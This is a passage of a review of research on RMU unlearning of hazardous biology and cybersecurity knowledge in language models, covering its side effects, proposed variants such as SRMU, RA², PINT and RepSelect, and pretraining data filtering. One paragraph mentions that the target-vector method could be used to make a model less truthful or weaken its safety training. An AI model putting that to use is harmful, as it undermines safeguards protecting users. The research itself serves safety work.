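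Huu-Tien and colleagues see control over such traits as both a hidden risk and a possible use. A developer could make an unlearned model more truthful, or have it write coherent text where RMU would produce gibberish. When another language model compared the variant's outputs, a meaningful vector often gave more grammatical text than a random one on WMDP questions, but worse text on MMLU questions. A malicious developer could also use the method to make a model less truthful or weaken its safety training. The researchers therefore recommend that developers document the forget set, retain set and target vector, and have them reviewed before release. They add that their experiments do not show that every trait can be controlled this way.

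### Traces in unrelated answers

Even when an unlearned model answers correctly, its answers may differ from the original model's in ways a reader would miss. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a response came from the original model or an unlearned one. They report over 90% accuracy, even on prompts unrelated to the forget set, and find that larger models are easier to detect.

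How accurately a classifier detects RMU depends on whether it reads the model's activations or only its written answers. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, an online summary of the research, reports accuracy generally above 90% from the final activations. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a list of published results, gives accuracies of 96% for Yi-34B, 79% for Llama-3.1-8B, 77% for Qwen2.5-14B and 54% for Zephyr-7B when the classifier reads only the written answers to MMLU questions. Guessing would score 50%. The 14B model was no easier to detect than the 8B one, so the evidence that detection gets easier with size comes mainly from the smallest and largest models, which also come from different developers.

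MMLU has too few virology and computer security questions to explain the result for Yi-34B. A classifier that correctly classified every answer to those questions and guessed on the rest would score about 51%.

The traces show that RMU has some effect outside hazardous contexts, whereas the two researchers who inspected Zephyr RMU had roughly concluded that it was inactive there. In Yi-34B, Chen and colleagues found a shift in the activations on unrelated questions at layer 13, one of the layers that RMU adjusts, though the shift did not always appear at the final layer.

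An unlearned model's answer may be detectably different but just as good. Almost any further training changes how a model writes, so the traces may not be specific to unlearning. Chen and colleagues are more concerned about security, since someone who knew that a model had been through unlearning might try to work out what it had lost.

### Which effects more than one group has found

The evidence is strongest for incoherent text on the forget topic and weakest for the changes in behaviour.

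| Effect of RMU | Found by | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent or less fluent text on the forget topic | Li and colleagues; Pal and colleagues; *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*; Chen and colleagues | Several, including 7B and 34B |
| Lower MT-Bench score | Li and colleagues; Doshi and Cooper Stickland | 7B, 8B, 34B and Mixtral-8x7B |
| Worse mathematical reasoning | Wang and colleagues; Jha and colleagues | 14B; 8B |
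| Preference for one answer letter | *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* | 2B |
| Truthfulness shifted by the target vector | Huu-Tien and colleagues | 7B |
| Detectable traces in written answers to unrelated questions | Chen and colleagues | 8B, 14B and 34B |

The two findings on mathematics do not closely replicate each other, because Jha and colleagues removed songs and books and gave the retain loss little weight. The studies of reasoning and of detectable traces share an author, Sijia Liu of Michigan State University, so they are not fully independent.

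The evidence is also limited by model size. The largest model in the reasoning experiments has 14 billion parameters, and Huu-Tien and colleagues warn that their own tests, on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, may have missed effects that appear only in larger models.

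## Published changes meant to reduce the damage

Researchers have proposed several changes to RMU, and several alternatives to it, to preserve more harmless knowledge. Each addresses a suspected cause of the damage. Dang and colleagues designed Adaptive RMU for layers where the fixed target vector is too short. Huu-Tien and colleagues added noise to reduce the harm from stray forget tokens, and Wang and colleagues built R²MU because Wikipedia articles contain few long chains of reasoning. Other researchers attribute the damage to the retain set, to the features that RMU disturbs, or to where it moves activations on hazardous text.

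### Retain text closer to the forget topic

With Wikitext as the retain set, the training data contains hardly any harmless biology. Training can therefore lower both losses by disturbing the model's activations on hazardous biology alone or on everything that reads like a biology paper. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, suggest that their own RMU models may have learned to treat all biology as dangerous. They did not test this, and Li and colleagues' measurements on Yi-34B count against the most extreme version of the idea, because activations on general biology papers kept nearly their original length.

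Dang and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by adding harmless biology and computing to the retain set with Adaptive RMU, but the model forgot almost nothing at most layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* repeated the comparison on Zephyr-7B with RMU, Adaptive RMU and a new variant called SRMU (Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

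| Method | Retain text | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| RMU | Wikitext | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| RMU | same subject | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | Wikitext | 25.3 | 26.7 | 55.0 |
| Adaptive RMU | same subject | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | Wikitext | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 |
| SRMU | same subject | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

When the retain text came from the same subject as the forget text, RMU forgot much less and lost more general knowledge. The weaker forgetting fits the conflict between the forget and retain losses, since the two biology sets share 20.8% of their individual words and the two cybersecurity sets share 27.5%. The MMLU score was probably lower because biology papers and computer code cover far fewer of the test's subjects than an encyclopedia does, so they protect less of the knowledge it measures.

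These scores do not show whether closer retain text preserved knowledge of virology and computer security, where it should help most. The paper reports only the overall MMLU score, which barely reflects those two subjects.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) used SUITE, a dataset with a more finely graded retain set. If the model has to forget the Challenger disaster, for example, the closest retain question is when that space shuttle first flew. Other questions cover progressively more distant topics, and some share only words or sentence structure with the forget set. Training on this data significantly improved every unlearning method in the study except RMU.

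Better retain data can therefore reduce the damage for some methods, but it does not seem to help RMU. This suggests that the retain set is only part of the cause, and that something in RMU's forget loss prevents the model from learning fine distinctions.

### Disturbing selected features

SRMU's developers think the problem is that RMU pushes on every position in an activation, whether or not that position has anything to do with the forget topic. SRMU keeps RMU's two losses but changes the target. It first gives each position an importance score:

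I = log(1 + v_f / (v_r + ε))

Here v_f is the position's average value on forget text, v_r is its average on retain text, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing all the scores by the largest one puts them on a scale up to 1. The new target is then:

target = c · V · I

V is a random choice of +1 or −1 for each position, and the multiplication is position by position.

Suppose one position averages 3 on forget text and 0.5 on retain text, while another averages 2 on both. Their scores are log 7 = 1.95 and log 2 = 0.69, or 1 and 0.36 after scaling. The second position, which both kinds of text share, therefore gets a target about a third as large as the first. The method reduces the push on shared features but doesn't remove it. It also pushes positions with scores near zero, because their targets are close to zero rather than to their original values.

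With Wikitext as the retain set, SRMU scored 0.2 points higher than RMU on MMLU, a difference of about 28 questions, which is too small to mean much. In the more interesting test, where the forget and retain sets overlapped, SRMU removed 57% of the model's above-chance accuracy on WMDP, while RMU removed 33%, and SRMU's MMLU score was slightly higher. The gain on WMDP came mostly from biology. In cybersecurity, SRMU scored within a point of Adaptive RMU. SRMU's developers say it remains effective when the two sets overlap, but its WMDP scores of 37% and 38% are still far above chance.

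Other tests in the paper give mixed support to the idea that selectivity explains the benefit. Without the importance scores, MMLU accuracy fell to 51.7%, from 57.1% with the full method. However, removing the scores also lengthens the target vector, and Dang and colleagues had found that longer targets lower MMLU by themselves. The developers also tried two other scoring formulas. One favours positions that are active on both kinds of text, which is the opposite of what the theory implies, yet it did better than a stricter formula that selects only positions specific to the forget set.

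The signs in V mattered far more. MMLU accuracy fell to 28.8% when every sign was positive and to 24.8% when every sign was negative. The all-positive result is surprising because RMU's own random vector has no negative entries and typically points only about 30 degrees away from a vector of equal positive entries. The paper doesn't explain the collapse, but it suggests that the target's direction can greatly affect what the model keeps, even if it has little effect on forgetting.

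### Sending activations towards harmless text

In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain the damage mainly in terms of direction. They argue that a random target moves activations into a region that later layers cannot process, and that harmless prompts mentioning something close to the forget topic then have their activations pulled into the same region.

Their method, Retain-Anchored Attraction (RA²), chooses the destination from the retain set. It keeps a set of anchors (typical activations on retain text) and updates them during training. For each forget token, it finds the few nearest anchors and trains the model to turn the token's activation towards them, with more weight on the closest. At a higher layer, it also matches activations on retain text to the frozen copy's, much as RMU does.

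Ling and colleagues compared the two methods at similar levels of forgetting. The table shows accuracy on harmless questions, in per cent.

| Test | RMU | RA² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MMLU questions | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| MMLU questions with forget-related content inserted | 51.5 | 55.7 |
| MMLU questions after a question from WMDP | 29.4 | 43.0 |
| MMLU questions after a cue close to the forget topic | 50.0 | 56.2 |

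RMU and RA² perform equally well on ordinary questions, so MMLU scores alone give no reason to prefer either. They differ when the prompt is close to the forget topic. In one example, both models correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. When the question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity, the RMU model produced a fragment of nonsense, while the RA² model still answered correctly.

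This is good evidence that forgetting doesn't require RMU's loss of accuracy near the forget topic. It is weaker evidence that the destination causes the loss, because RA² also moves the retain loss to a higher layer. RA² doesn't remove the problem, since placing a WMDP question first still lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with unlearning, because an unrelated question at the start of a prompt can lower any model's accuracy.

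### Removing the link to the next token

Shkabrii and colleagues attribute the damage to the collapse of all forget-set activations to one point. A model reproduces a text by computing an activation from the words so far and predicting the next token from it. To prevent this, they argue, activations on forget text must carry no information about the next token, but they can still differ from one another. Their method, PINT (Prefix-representation Independence of the Next Token), imposes only this weaker requirement.

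PINT measures that information with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, a statistic that is zero only when two quantities are independent. With the comparison rule that Shkabrii and colleagues use for tokens, PINT's forget loss P can be written as:

P = (1/n²) · Σ_w ‖ Σ_t (φ(t) − φ̄) ‖²

Here n is the number of forget tokens. The outer sum runs over each distinct next token w, and the inner sum over the positions t that w follows. φ(t) is the activation, transformed so that the measure can detect complicated relationships, and φ̄ is the average of φ(t) over all positions. If the activations before "yeast" are typical of the whole set, their differences from the average cancel out and "yeast" adds nothing to the loss. If they cluster somewhere unusual, the model could use that cluster to predict "yeast", and the loss is positive.

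The retain loss has the same form as RMU's, but PINT computes both losses at the final layer.

Shkabrii and colleagues prove that a small RMU forget loss F implies a small P. The proof compares the two losses on the same activations and has three steps:

1. The squared length of a sum of vectors is at most the number of vectors times the sum of their squared lengths. If the most common next token follows a share p of the positions, no group contains more than p·n vectors. So P is at most p times the average squared distance between φ(t) and the average φ̄.
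2. The average squared distance from a set of points to their own mean is never larger than to any other point. Replacing φ̄ with the transformed target vector can therefore only increase the figure.
3. The transformation stretches distances by at most some fixed factor L. The average squared distance to the transformed target is therefore at most L² times the average squared distance to the target itself, which is F.

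Together these give:

P ≤ L² · p · F

If RMU succeeds completely, F is zero and P must be zero too, but P can also be zero when F is not. Suppose the activations on some forget text are (1, 2) half the time and (3, 2) the other half, and that "yeast" and "sugar" follow each of them equally often. The activation then doesn't help predict the next word, so P is zero. But for the target vector (3.9, 5.2), F is 14.85, and no choice of target could bring it below 1, because the two activations are 2 apart. This state satisfies PINT's objective, while training with RMU would continue until the two activations were the same.

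The proof shows that PINT's requirement is weaker, but not that meeting it does less harm. It also assumes that RMU acts on the final layer, whereas Li and colleagues applied it to a middle one. A second theorem in the paper links P to memorisation by showing that the model's accuracy at predicting forgotten text, beyond what it would get by guessing common words, is at most a model-dependent constant times the square root of P.

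The most direct evidence on side effects is the experiment with invented people, in which PINT kept nearly all the knowledge of university subjects that RMU destroyed. PINT also brought accuracy on the occupations close to chance, so it did not do better simply by forgetting less. This result would be expected if the collapse caused the damage, but the methods also apply their losses at different layers.

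Shkabrii and colleagues also tested how well each method made a model forget the exact wording of BBC news articles. When the model had forgotten as much as one retrained without the articles, PINT had kept 91% of its performance on related text, and RMU had kept 68%. But PINT trained every layer in this test, while RMU trained only part of three layers. The result also depended on how they measured forgetting. When they asked questions about the articles instead, every method lost at least a third of its performance before it reached the retrained model's level.

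PINT also worked on Llama-3-70B, a much larger model than most unlearning studies use. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. RMU was not run on that model, so these results don't show whether PINT works better than RMU at that size.

At moderate strength, PINT often replaces a forgotten fact with a fluent but made-up answer. After a model was trained to forget a fictional author whose father was a florist, its output described the father as an actor. Such answers are close to what a retrained model produces and read better than gibberish, but a user could believe them. At greater strength, the model often produces no answer. Each PINT training step on WMDP also takes about twice as long as an RMU step.

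### Avoiding features that harmless text also uses

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) argues that most unlearning methods damage general capability because they change the directions in which activations on forget text vary most, and harmless text relies on the same directions. For WMDP biology, the directions that vary most correspond to broad ideas such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and some to words as common as "the", while those that vary least respond to narrow details.

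RepSelect (Representation Selectivity) computes the change to the weights that would make the forget text less probable. It then finds the strongest directions in that change, 512 by default, and shrinks each one in proportion to its strength. It applies the remaining change, which is mostly in the weaker directions, in a single update.

The measurements support part of this account. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions for forget text also account for 36.4% of the variation in activations on retain text, so changing them will disturb harmless text. Sondej and colleagues also describe the weaker directions as more specific to the forget set, but their measurements show the opposite. The ten strongest directions account for 4.3 times as large a share of the variation on forget text as on retain text, while the ratio for the weakest directions they analysed is 1.4. The weak directions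 seem safer to change because activations on harmless text vary little along them, rather than because they are more specific to hazardous text. Follow-up tests are consistent with this explanation, since the method worked better when it found the strongest directions from retain text rather than forget text.

In the comparison with RMU, Sondej and colleagues stopped training each method's model once its predictions on Wikipedia passages had drifted the same set distance from the original model's, so retained performance was nearly equal by design. They also had each model continue 57 passages of harmless text and measured the word overlap with the real continuations. The original model scored 31.3%, RMU 31.1% and RepSelect 30.8%.

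Within the limit, RepSelect lowered the average probability of each token in the correct answers to biology questions from 16.0% to 2.0%, while RMU barely changed it. RepSelect therefore achieved more forgetting for the same measured harm, but it did not retain more than RMU. The original model scored about 71% on MMLU. RepSelect scored 69% to 70% under the tighter limits that Sondej and colleagues tried, but only 61% and 49% under the two loosest. The other methods stayed between 68% and 72%.

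Khoriaty and colleagues also try to separate features, but they leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene while it runs. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a mixture of thousands of features, only a few of which should be active at once. Many of these features match a recognisable concept. To choose which features to act on, they first select those that rarely fire on harmless biology papers, then keep the five or ten that fire most often on the biology forget set.

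An earlier study, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, set such features to a negative value whenever they were active at all, and found that RMU did better. Khoriaty and colleagues thought this intervened too often, because features are rarely exactly zero, so they intervened only when a feature passed a threshold. Their Clamp Prime version then changes that feature, while their Refusal Clamp version instead changes a single feature associated with refusing requests.

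They tested both on Google's gemma-2-2b. The harmless questions came from four MMLU subjects, namely history, geography, human ageing and college computer science.

| Method | WMDP biology | Four MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| none | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

RMU kept all of its accuracy on the harmless questions, while Refusal Clamp lost 12% of its above-chance accuracy. This contradicts Khoriaty and colleagues, who list fewer side effects than RMU as one of their contributions. Refusal Clamp scores higher only on a combined measure, 0.82 to 0.81, which multiplies the share of harmless accuracy kept by the share of hazardous accuracy removed. If the formula squared the share of harmless accuracy kept, to give it more weight, Refusal Clamp would score 0.72 and RMU would still score 0.81.

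The test is also poorly suited to the method. Selecting features using harmless biology papers should protect knowledge of harmless biology, but human ageing is the only one of the four subjects that relates to it. Conditional clamping might do better than RMU in virology or college biology, and these results would not show it.

### Leaving the material out of training

All of these methods try to remove knowledge that a network has already combined with other knowledge. Filtering the training data avoids that problem by removing the unwanted text before training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities after filtering biology text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained models at Anthropic without text that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about weapons. On a test of harmful knowledge,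 accuracy above the level of random guessing fell by 33%, and useful abilities stayed intact.

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a more detailed test of selectivity, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data of several versions and compared these with unfiltered models of the same size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

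Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins and left the average for other proteins almost unchanged. It raised the prediction loss on viral proteins by about 0.4 in the 650-million-parameter models, while the loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any size. The researchers also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model size to the largest, filtered models improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the safeguard "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable".

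These results concern protein models, and there are reasons to doubt that chatbots would behave the same way. Protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so a filter can sort by that label, but a web page about vaccines has no such label. Protein models also never receive harmless questions that happen to name a virus. The non-viral score is an average over 3,000 varied proteins, so it could miss losses among the closest relatives of viral proteins, just as the overall MMLU score can miss losses in virology. The strictest filter removed some of those relatives on purpose. Maiwald and colleagues did not compare filtering with RMU.

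### Why the results are hard to rank

The table sets out one comparison with RMU for each method. Higher scores are better throughout, but the scores measure different things.

| Method | Test of retained performance | RMU | New method | Forgetting compared with RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRMU | MMLU, with retain text from the same subject | 51.9 | 52.5 | More |
| RA² | MMLU questions after a WMDP question | 29.4 | 43.0 | Similar |
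| PINT | University subjects of invented people | 19 | 97 | Similar |
| RepSelect | Word overlap with harmless passages | 31.1 | 30.8 | Much more |
| Refusal Clamp | Four MMLU subjects | 58.3 | 53.5 | More |

Across the rows, the apparent damage from RMU ranges from none to the loss of most of the knowledge the model should keep. Much of that variation comes from the tests. PINT's 78-point advantage and RepSelect's small deficit provide little evidence about which of the two would better preserve knowledge of virology, because neither test includes virology questions. The models also range from one billion parameters, in the experiment with invented people, to eight billion in the RepSelect comparison.

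The level of forgetting matters too, since any method can retain more by forgetting less. Ling and colleagues compared the methods at equal forgetting, and Sondej and colleagues compared them at equal harm. Shkabrii and colleagues traced the whole trade-off for each method, because choosing a single version of each can change which one looks best. PINT averaged 0.95 over their benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means full forgetting with no loss, and no other method averaged more than 0.90.

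Tuning is another source of difference. Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 settings across all methods, which took roughly 2,000 hours on high-end processors. Sondej and colleagues gave each method 30 trials and chose the settings that made forgetting hardest to reverse, not those that preserved the most knowledge. In their WMDP experiments, both groups also ran RMU with retain text on the same subject as the forget text. Li and colleagues had rejected that choice, and the SRMU results show how badly RMU can perform with such text.

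Finally, each comparison in the table comes from the people who proposed the new method. They know their own method best and have more reason to keep adjusting it when it does badly. They also choose the test, and a test designed around a weakness of RMU, such as difficulty separating two facts about the same person, will favour a method built to fix that weakness.
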